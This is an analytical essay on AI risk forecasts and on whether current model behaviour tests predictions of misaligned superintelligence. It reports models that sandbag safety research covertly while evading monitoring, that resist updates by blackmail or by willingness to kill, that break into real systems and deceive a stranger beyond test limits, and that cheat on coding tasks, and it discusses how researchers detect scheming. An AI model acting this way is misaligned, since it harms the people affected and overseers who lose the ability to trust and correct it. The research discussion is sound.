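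The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was readier to rely on theory. Evidence about AI can't easily settle this disagreement, because the two sides would read the same evidence differently. For example, ten participants thought the risk of catastrophe would be higher if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no difference.

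Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a superforecaster from the original tournament argued that the result counts against the concerned group. He thought that if a long chain of reasoning fails to persuade careful people with good records after many hours, its supporters should trust it less. Others replied that the organisers had picked the sceptics for their scepticism, and that some of the concerned participants had equally good forecasting records. He accepted the point about selection, but noted that the less selected superforecasters in the tournament hadn't changed their minds either. This is some evidence against the arguments. It would be stronger if superforecasters had a record of recognising sound arguments about unprecedented technology, but their scores on AI so far don't suggest one.

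Another commenter objected that the study's definition of catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the danger, because he expected most AI takeovers to leave many people alive and the economy growing. The organisers had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were 32% and 1%. A broader definition therefore narrows the gap in relative terms but leaves most of it.

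### Asking the same people again

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public over three years. It asks the same people some questions twice, so it can show whether recent progress has changed their long-range views.

In its first survey, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares those answers with new ones from April and May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89,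 which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

Panel members therefore changed their minds in the direction that the scored tournament questions would suggest, but not by much. Forecasters who publish their own dates have moved more visibly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* finds that nearly everyone it tracks who changed their date in 2025 moved it later, but everyone who changed it between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These forecasters follow AI closely and choose to announce new dates, so they probably react faster than the panel.

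The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't happen is included, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a median in the late 2050s. The institute hadn't asked this question before, so the answers don't show whether forecasts have changed.

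The question is also about what other panel members will say, which is easy to misread. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers pointed out an error in how it had presented a question of this type.

The panel's short-range forecasts suggest that its members still underestimate the pace of AI progress. At the start of the survey, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. That matched METR's original trend, but by then the doubling time was closer to four months. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

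The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week. If its 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's was, it is about seven hours. The tasks have changed since the survey, so the comparison is rough, but the experts' date looks years too late. Their 2050 date may be too late as well, though they could be wrong about coding tasks and still right that mastering every office job will take decades. The survey closed before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so any response to those will appear only in later rounds.

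### Whether to use such numbers at all

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there is no comparable set of past events for AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from an accepted theory, but nobody has such a theory of how advanced AI will behave. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement. They normally show that it deserves trust by making many similar predictions and seeing how they turn out, which they can't do for extinction.

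Forecasts of rare disasters get little feedback when nothing happens. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of a series of independent disasters, another gives 0.1%, and none of them happens. Each non-event favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.009, so it would take about 250 of them to reach a ratio of 10. The concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% are much further apart, but a century without a catastrophe would still favour the sceptics by a ratio of only 1.25.

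Rosenberg and colleagues concede much of this, writing of technology forecasts over such long periods that "there is no evidence that anyone can do this well". Their data also show how unstable the answers can be. They asked the concerned group to imagine that AI had caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe in that case was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour, so the disasters went from being a reason for more worry to a reason for less.

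There is a little evidence on the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Philip Tetlock, one of their co-authors, in which experts predicted some political developments 25 years ahead better than simple historical averages did, though much less accurately than they did two years ahead. But those were slow-moving matters such as borders and nuclear arsenals, and a fast takeoff would be very different.

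The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions need some estimate. A government that does nothing about AI because the numbers are unreliable is acting as if the risk were small, and it has no better evidence that the risk is small than that it is large. One of the sceptics in the collaboration thought the exact figure hardly matters, because a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25% chance.

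A government can decide on cheap precautions without knowing which group to trust, but not on expensive ones. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group would expect it to lower the risk by 2 percentage points and the sceptics by 0.012 points, a difference of more than 160-fold. If the measure is cheap enough to be worth taking for 0.012 points, both groups can support it. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. A long halt to AI development could be worth its cost on the concerned group's estimate but far too expensive on the sceptics' estimate, and a government can learn almost nothing from the forecasters' records so far about which estimate to use.

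## Whether present AI behaviour tests forecasts of misaligned superintelligence

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study disagreed mostly about what happens once powerful AI exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are among the most pessimistic on that question. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods will kill everyone. Today's models are built with those methods, so their behaviour ought to be evidence for or against the forecast. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the forecast implies nothing anyone could check before the catastrophe. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and wrote the essay to answer critics who think their work will destroy the world.

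### What the book predicts

*IABIED Book Review* divides the book's thesis into four claims. First, general intelligence is powerful enough to transform or destroy the world, as humans have shown. Second, somebody will probably build a superintelligence this century. Third, giving a superintelligence aims compatible with human survival is so hard that the first one will almost certainly have other aims. Fourth, a superintelligence with other aims would cause human extinction as a side effect of using the world's matter and energy to pursue them.

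The prediction is conditional and has no date, so a long wait for superintelligence wouldn't count against it. Present models bear mainly on the third claim, because it is about how training works. Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network so that its behaviour scores better, rather than writing its aims directly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans developed drives that once served that purpose, such as a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex, and later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. A developer who rewards helpfulness might likewise get an AI that wants something else that coincides with helpfulness only during training.

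An experiment from 2022 shows this on a small scale. Researchers trained an AI to play the game CoinRun, always putting the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got it. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same rewards throughout training, so the rewards couldn't favour the aim the researchers had in mind.

The review explains the book's confidence by analogy with a lottery, in which a person can be nearly sure that her ticket will lose without knowing the winning number. Similarly, if almost all possible aims are fatal to humans, and training picks among them almost blindly, a forecaster can predict a fatal outcome without predicting which aim the AI will have.

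Barnett and colleagues deny that training is blind. Evolution can act only through the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. This is a good objection to the analogy with evolution, but gradient descent had the same direct control in CoinRun and still produced the wrong aim, because the training levels didn't distinguish it from the intended one. How far developers can predict an AI's aims depends on how well their training covers the situations the AI meets later.

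### Six cases and three explanations

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that implies something about earlier systems, not for a murderous superintelligence as proof. The closest they find is a list of six cases in the book's online supplement, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They reply that all six look human. They give only one human parallel, that Hitler was a real person, but parallels for the other five are easy to think of.

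| Case in the supplement | A human parallel |
|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, blackmailed and left itself secret notes | An employee who will do anything to avoid dismissal |
| Nine of ten models, in an invented scenario, were willing to kill a person rather than accept an update | Someone who kills to save his own life |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tasks, and one user saw it apologise and cheat again | A student who fakes results |
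| Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | An antisemite |
| ChatGPT flattered its users after an update | A courtier |
| Chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis or suicide | A cult leader |

The two sides compare different pairs of theories. Yudkowsky and Soares compare "alien drives" with the view that it is easy to make AIs nice, while Barnett and colleagues compare "alien drives" with "human drives". Suppose a case like Grok's had a 30% chance of occurring by 2025 if AIs have alien drives, 30% if they have human ones, and 5% if niceness is easy to train. The case would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by a likelihood ratio of 6, but the ratio between alien and human drives would be 1, so both sides could be right about the comparison they chose.

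Human-like misbehaviour is weak evidence about whether a model's drives are human or alien, because a model with strange aims would still have learned to imitate people from their writing. Behaviour that no human shows would be better evidence. The If Anyone Builds It supplement describes models that drift into gibberish when left to talk to each other, bad prose by GPT-5 that other models praised, and a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. These cases make "alien" a fair word for how models sometimes act. They are weaker evidence about what a model would do with power, since a model can have odd taste in prose without having aims that require anyone's death.

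The way a behaviour starts can also look alien. In a reply to the essay, the commenter S.K. points out that Grok apparently started calling itself Hitler after an xAI employee told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Very few people would react that way to such an instruction from their employer. The example also weakens the essay's argument that models act strangely mainly when somebody attacks them with peculiar inputs, because this input came from the company and was meant to help.

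Human-like AI is also less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues suggest. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reader objected that one human with that much power would also be a disaster, since his preferences would differ from everybody else's. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with alien drives might still refuse to seize power, but considers relying on this extremely dangerous. If both the reader and the paper are right, the argument over whether AIs are "alien" matters less than either side suggests.

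Yudkowsky and Soares also cannot claim much credit for foreseeing the cheating. Another reader in the same discussion cited a 1998 paper in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles and collected the reward repeatedly. Specialists already knew that AIs exploit badly chosen rewards, and someone who thinks superintelligence will be safe could have predicted that they would keep doing so.

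### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky has answered such complaints by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the points along the way. This is sometimes true. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion. A chess player facing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can predict that she will lose without being able to predict its moves.

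Critics have offered counterexamples. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month. People who predicted in early 2020 that Covid would infect millions within five months also had a figure for the second month. Climate scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also have forecasts for 2040 and 2070, even though they can't predict the weather two months ahead. None of these forecasters could predict everything about the interval, such as the asteroid's colour, but each could predict the things that followed from the theory behind the forecast.

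The cases where only the endpoint is predictable also rest on theories that people have tested thousands of times, by watching atoms decay and Stockfish win at chess. Barnett sees no comparable reason to expect AI development to reach one particular end state however people get there. He also thinks the chess analogy assumes too much, because it treats all AIs as one player, all humans as the other, and the future as a game that one of them must lose.

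Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI with bad aims to behave well until it can win. This would explain why nobody has caught an AI carrying out a plan to kill everyone, but it also means that the absence of such cases can't support their theory. Accepting the theory would therefore require excellent reasons from elsewhere.

But unless takeoff is very sudden, AIs don't become perfect deceivers all at once, so the theory should imply that early systems deceive people clumsily and sometimes get caught. The first case in the table is of this kind, which makes it more useful than the other five. Other predictions are harder to use as tests. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying there is a decent chance that companies will get AI-induced psychosis under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". His theory is consistent with the cases either stopping or continuing.

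### Ngo's request for a successful prediction

In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on this, asking what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance. The theory describes an agent that weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky's fears depend partly on the claim that an AI good enough at solving new problems will plan this way.

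Yudkowsky answered that it predicts people will want some things more than others, and that a person whose way of making money becomes illegal will look for a way round the law. Ngo objected that any theory can predict facts people already know. Yudkowsky compared this to a complaint about evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everybody already knew that, but he argued that it is still a prediction, because without evolution organisms would have no reason to enjoy reproducing rather than, for example, rolling down hills.

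Yudkowsky added that he would love to have a theory with detailed and confirmed advance predictions, but doesn't have one. He said he has to reason from what people have already seen, because natural selection and humans are the only major examples of general intelligence. He argued that someone lost in a forest without a map should still guess which way is north, but walk with less confidence than if she had one. Ngo agreed that she should guess, but said that very clever people have often overestimated how well a beautiful theory fits old data, and that testing predictions is about the only reliable protection against this. He thought Yudkowsky was ignoring the warning sign.

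Yudkowsky's answer is reasonable for someone who is moderately confident, but it is hard to reconcile with a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The fewer tests a theory has passed, the more its supporters should allow for a mistake they haven't noticed. In the same conversation, he admitted one such mistake from his debate with Robin Hanson about self-improving AI, where he had missed the duller possibility that AI would become powerful simply by using huge amounts of computing power.

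In another session, Ngo asked what abilities Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, that AI would have before reaching general intelligence. Yudkowsky said that none especially came to mind, and that his view of the future didn't imply he should know. But they then found that they disagreed about scientific research. Ngo expected that AIs would become better at it than a person of low intelligence while still lacking general intelligence, and Yudkowsky didn't. Ngo called Yudkowsky's view a strong prediction.

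In November 2026, as Williams reported, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is well beyond a person of low intelligence. If today's models lack general intelligence, Ngo was right. If they have it, Yudkowsky's prediction still stands, but then companies are already selling access to general intelligence, and he needs to explain why the danger is still to come. Yudkowsky also said it would be weird if AIs that talk like people and could run companies stayed poor at science for a long time. Less than four years passed between GPT-4 and the Riemann proof, which fits that view, though he never specified how long he meant.

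### If the forecast is untestable, so is its denial

Daniel Kokotajlo, who regards his own views as a less extreme version of MIRI's, has replied to Barnett that no theory is unfalsifiable by itself, only relative to another theory that implies the same observations. If the forecast of doom and the forecast of a good outcome make the same predictions until it is too late, nobody can test one against the other, and it makes no sense to reject only the forecast of doom as untestable. A person can still reject it as unlikely to begin with, but that needs a separate argument.

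One reader answered that a claim can be easier to refute than its opposite. Jesus's return would immediately refute "Jesus will not return", but no day without it refutes "Jesus will return". Kokotajlo replied that anyone who expects a return must give some chance to its happening tomorrow, so each day without it counts slightly against the claim. In the same way, years without a disaster can test the theory of doom, though slowly. If the theory implies a 5% chance each year of some unmistakable disaster and its denial implies none, five years without one multiply the odds that the theory is true by 0.95^5, or about 0.77.

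Yudkowsky's rule that today's belief must equal the average of one's expected later beliefs applies to both sides. He and Soares count the six cases as support for their view, so they must count a lasting shortage of such cases as evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues count millions of friendly conversations as evidence against doom, so they must count frightening behaviour by a model as evidence for it. Neither side has said how much such evidence should change its estimate.

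The symmetry argument is a reason not to dismiss the forecast, but it doesn't justify near certainty. If the two theories have implied the same observations so far, that certainty must come from reasoning alone. Several people in the forum discussion defended this, arguing that a valid chain of logic is evidence and that some dangers won't appear until models are very capable. They are right about the logic, but the claim that training can't reliably produce the intended aims is empirical. Barnett started instead from the record of earlier technologies, which mostly turned out well, and put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%. He favours going ahead with AI despite that risk, because he thinks most people alive today will die without the medical progress it could bring.

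### Whether understanding human values was ever the hard part

In one of Yudkowsky's early thought experiments, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine blows up the building, and the explosion throws her out and kills her. The wish left out nearly everything the man cared about, and he could never have listed it all.

GPT-4 would not make this mistake. It gives a sensible answer when asked what the man wants, and it can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can. In 2023 Barnett argued that, according to MIRI's early writing, a large part of the problem was putting human values into a form a machine could use. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares should become more optimistic because this part had turned out to be much easier than expected.

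MIRI's side replied that Barnett had misread the argument. They said a superintelligence would obviously be good at predicting what people say and want, and that MIRI had written this many times, including in its first technical research agenda in 2014. The hard part was always to make the AI care about what people want, since it could understand their wishes without caring about them, as a skilled fraudster does with his victim. On this reading, AIs that understand human values were almost as likely under the theory of doom as under its rivals, so their arrival is only weak evidence against it.

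MIRI's defenders conceded that they hadn't expected AI to become so fluent before it could match humans at science in general, and that some of their ideas about AI had to change. They were wrong about the order in which abilities arrive. This mistake doesn't refute the argument about caring, but it is a reason to trust their picture of AI development a little less.

Barnett also says that his critics keep responding as if he claimed only that language models understand instructions, when he also claims that they carry them out as people intended. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of a chatbot that will explain that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, and then encourage them six hours into a conversation with such a person. They suggest that the model may have other aims, but allow that it may only have lost track of what it knows. The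 argument has therefore moved from whether models understand people to whether a model's doing what people want today is evidence that the model wants it too.

### When good behaviour is hardly evidence

An AI that has good intentions and an AI that behaves well only because people are watching will act the same way while they are watched. Even many observations of good behaviour therefore do little to distinguish the two hypotheses, because the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. Developers make the problem worse by training models to look friendly, since this makes friendly behaviour likely under both hypotheses.

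Barnett and colleagues answer that this reasoning would make every kindness suspicious. They give the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be trying to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. This is right about coworkers because people know a great deal about them, and hardly any are poisoners. Nobody has met a superintelligence, so the argument depends on how far experience with people, or with weaker AIs, applies to one.

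Good behaviour counts against some kinds of misaligned AI. Suppose someone thinks a model has an 80% chance of being well-meaning, a 15% chance of being a clumsy schemer that gives itself away once in a thousand tests, and a 5% chance of being a perfect schemer that never does. The model then passes 5,000 tests. A clumsy schemer would have had only a 0.7% chance of passing them all, so that possibility is nearly ruled out, and the chance that the model is well-meaning rises to 94%. But the chance that it is a perfect schemer also rises, from 5% to 5.9%, and another million clean tests would hardly change either number.

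Everyday experience with AI is evidence, as Barnett and colleagues argue, but Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it can't exclude the case they fear most. S.K. adds that no present model could survive without humans or take over, so even one with terrible aims would gain nothing by trying. On that view, everyone should expect to have seen no takeover plots so far.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to win, and "after", when it would win if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp. They expect AIs to spend years in a position like Microsoft's, able to resist outsiders' control in many ways but unable to conquer the world, and they expect developers to be able to find and correct faults during that time. If AIs with bad aims pass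 slowly through this middle range, some will overestimate their chances and try to win too early. A long period with many such AIs and no serious attempts would count against Yudkowsky and Soares, while a few determined attempts would count heavily for them.

Other evidence could come sooner, provided that a scheming model either doesn't detect that it is being observed or can't avoid leaving a trace. Researchers can look at what models did when the information they had suggested that the consequences were real and nobody would check. They can replay one situation many times and change a single fact, such as whether the target is a real person. They can also give a model the same task under two descriptions and compare the average results. This would reveal a model that deliberately underperforms under one description, even if each answer on its own looks like an honest failure. Finally,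 they can test models in conditions that the training never covered.

The most direct method would be to find signs inside the network that the model thinks it is being tested, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers would first have to try this on models in which colleagues had planted a secret aim, because otherwise nobody would know how reliable a finding of no misbehaviour was. None of these methods can truthfully present a model with a situation in which it could overcome human control.

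### Claude models in real systems

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

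Yudkowsky and Soares would expect models under pressure to pursue a target in unintended ways, while Barnett and colleagues would expect occasional human-like recklessness that developers then correct. The cases are evidence against the view that models were already reliably careful, but they do little to distinguish between these two expectations. The lack of concealment is weak evidence against scheming, because a model that believed it was in a simulation had no reason to hide anything.

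Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but it doesn't give a rate, because in most of the transcripts the model had no chance to do anything similar. The reviewer was a Claude model, so anyone who suspects Claude of scheming will give its verdict less weight.

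The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a more informative case in which it gave Claude Mythos 5 a practice challenge, this time deliberately with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it deceived a stranger to try to get harmful code into his software project. Anthropic called this a severe form of dishonesty.

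When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the rate of attacks didn't fall. The replay, described in the institute's October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, tested whether the model had attacked because it took everything for a game. Asked separately, the model often said that attacking the person would be harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares described the same pattern with the psychotic users, in which a model knows that an action is wrong and does it anyway. The pattern counts against Barnett's claim that models reliably act on what they understand. But the replay doesn't rule out the game explanation, because a model that thinks it is in a test may not believe the testers when they say that the target is real.

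Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute, using the same data, disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the attack rate stays low in replays that models can't recognise as tests, it will support Barnett and colleagues, who expect developers to make AI safer by finding and fixing faults. If the rate rises again in those replays, it will support Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to improve mainly surface behaviour.

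In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the incidents on poor security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is a very human fault. But Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier models, so finding them had not been enough to remove them.

### A model that held back on safety research

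OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported a different kind of misbehaviour. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when it helped with AI safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described as work to make AI either more capable or safer. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated aim was capability and about 10% when it was safety. The model didn't tell anyone that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it.

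Yudkowsky and Soares would probably recognise this pattern, because training gave the model a motive that nobody had chosen, the model acted on it secretly, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, so the increase also fits badly with the essay's claim that models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became steadily easier to control. In AI 2027, the fictional Agent-4 sabotages safety research too, but to protect its own plans.

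OpenAI found no such plan. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, would trouble many people. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. Human employees also sometimes quietly do a bad job on projects they disapprove of, so Barnett and colleagues can claim this case as evidence of "human drives" as easily as the other cases. Suppose such a finding had a 20% chance of appearing by the end of 2026 if models have alien drives, 15% if they have human ones, and 3% if niceness is easy to train. It would then be only 1.3 times as likely if models have alien drives as if they have human ones, but about 7 times as likely as if niceness is easy to train.

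It hardly matters for safety which of the first two explanations is right, because researchers who rely on AI to check other AIs need it to do its best or say that it won't. OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause of the gap. If it trains the gap away on these tasks, the useful test will be on safety work that the training didn't include. If the gap stays closed there, that would be evidence that developers can correct a model's motives as well as its visible behaviour. If the model starts to hold back elsewhere, that would be evidence that the training had only taught it which tasks developers check.

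## Predictions by those who think language models are the wrong road

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text that people have written. Some researchers think superintelligence will need a different kind of AI. If they are right, language models' rising time horizons and Olympiad scores are weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

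### Too early, or without warning

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a dependable grasp of the physical world, and that training them on more text won't fix this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus emphasises that they invent facts and reason unreliably. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may still use deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Both therefore think that forecasts which use language-model trends to predict superintelligence within a few years are too early. In the meantime, they should expect language models to keep failing at unfamiliar and physical tasks, and larger models to bring smaller and smaller gains.

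Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), agrees that language models will never become superintelligent, even with tools and further reinforcement learning. But he doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks there is a much more powerful and fairly simple method still undiscovered, and that the human brain proves it exists. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome, yet people with that same design learned to farm, write software and build rockets.

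Byrnes thinks language models became useful quickly because they imitate people, but that imitation can't take them beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. Once it understood as much as people do, it would need little more work to overtake them. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

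He guesses that turning a seemingly irrelevant brain-like AI into superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas AI 2027 puts the figure in the millions. The work would take two years at most and perhaps only a week. One gaming chip might be enough to train a human-level system. He expects this to happen between 2030 and 2050, in a world much like today's, without an economic boom or a series of smaller accidents to warn people.

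Years that pass without superintelligence are therefore weak evidence against him. If he spreads his probability evenly over 2030 to 2050, reaching 2035 without superintelligence rules out a quarter of it. The likelihood ratio in favour of someone who expects superintelligence much later would be only 1.3.

Byrnes's claims about language models are easier to test. He says they will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He also expected them to remain research aids, like search engines and programming software, rather than become independent researchers. That expectation looks less secure since METR's assessment of Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes had used the hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution that everyone had missed, as he thinks intelligence does. In *LLMs are still mostly powered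 by imitative learning, not RL*, from July 2026, he still attributes most of these models' abilities to imitation.

None of this refutes Byrnes's claim about the undiscovered method. A commenter on his essay replies at length with Christiano's point that a weaker version would come first and give some warning. The commenter argues that someone with a large data centre should be able to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual. If brain-like systems start doing useful work and improve over several years, Byrnes will have been wrong about the takeoff.

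Alexander argues that even if AI needs a new method, superintelligence isn't necessarily far away. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, under which something that has lasted t years has a t / (t + s) chance of lasting another s years. The transformer, the design behind language models, was nine years old in 2026. This gives a 9 / 12, or 75%, chance that the next advance of that size takes more than three further years, and a 25% chance that it comes sooner. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

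The rule is a poor basis for predicting a date, because it leaves out everything people know about AI and depends on 2026 being a typical moment in the transformer's lifespan. But it shows that people who expect superintelligence to take decades need some reason besides the limits of language models.

### A bet against short timelines

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), Barnett and Besiroglu, who later co-wrote the essay against Yudkowsky and Soares, offered an even-odds bet against the idea that AI was only a few years from being extremely dangerous. They would win if no more than one of seven things happened by 1 January 2026. Their bet is one of the clearest dated tests of the claim that fast forecasts were too early, though they weren't arguing for a different kind of AI.

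| Event | Had it happened? | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU | Unclear, since the usual published score is an average over 57 tasks | Guessing gives 25%, and scores were already on course for 90% |
| A training run using 10^30 operations, or hardware costing $1 billion to rent | Borderline on cost | The existing trend led there |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Yes | About 80% of the problems are routine |
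| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a coding test | Unclear, as developers moved to other tests | Incorrect programs could pass |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in July 2025 | Christiano may have overrated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at about human speed | No | Still a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

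Whether the cost criterion was met depends on the rental price of chips. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations would take very roughly 350 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, or about $1 billion at $3 an hour. The outcome of the bet doesn't depend on this criterion, because the two clear successes were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose. They had already conceded in 2023, before either success.

In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said he lost the bet because his timelines had been too long and because he hadn't noticed that existing trends already pointed to a loss. For example, he had believed that the MATH benchmark was full of hard competition problems until he downloaded it and looked.

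Barnett and Besiroglu's loss is weaker evidence for short timelines than a win would have been against them. They had argued that an AI close to general intelligence would find the seven tasks easy. Suppose the chance of two or more successes was 95% if general intelligence was less than ten years away, and 50% if it was further off. Two or more successes then favour the shorter timeline by 1.9 to 1, but fewer than two would have favoured the longer one by 10 to 1.

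Benchmarks generally do a poor job of distinguishing between the two sides. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about as well as everyone else. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote a later essay with Barnett and Besiroglu, expects human-level AI to take decades, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

Barnett had said much the same when he took the bet, so he didn't invent the explanation after losing. He also moved his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047.

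Another sceptic made vaguer predictions in December 2022, in the comments on *Updating my AI timelines*. He told Daniel Kokotajlo that in 2026 AI would still be in a "twilight of almost working", have little economic effect, and be able to do only short, self-contained tasks. Kokotajlo warned him that such vague terms would make it easy to change the standard later, and asked whether Copilot, a coding assistant that people were already using, counted as working. GPT-6 Astra can do week-long tasks, which contradicts the prediction about short tasks, and AI companies' revenue of tens of billions of dollars makes the "twilight" prediction hard to defend. But the sceptic also said he didn't see why general intelligence would soon follow even if Kokotajlo's predictions for 2026 came true, and the evidence so far doesn't refute that.

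### Marcus against Brundage

On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if Marcus wins, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. Early forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

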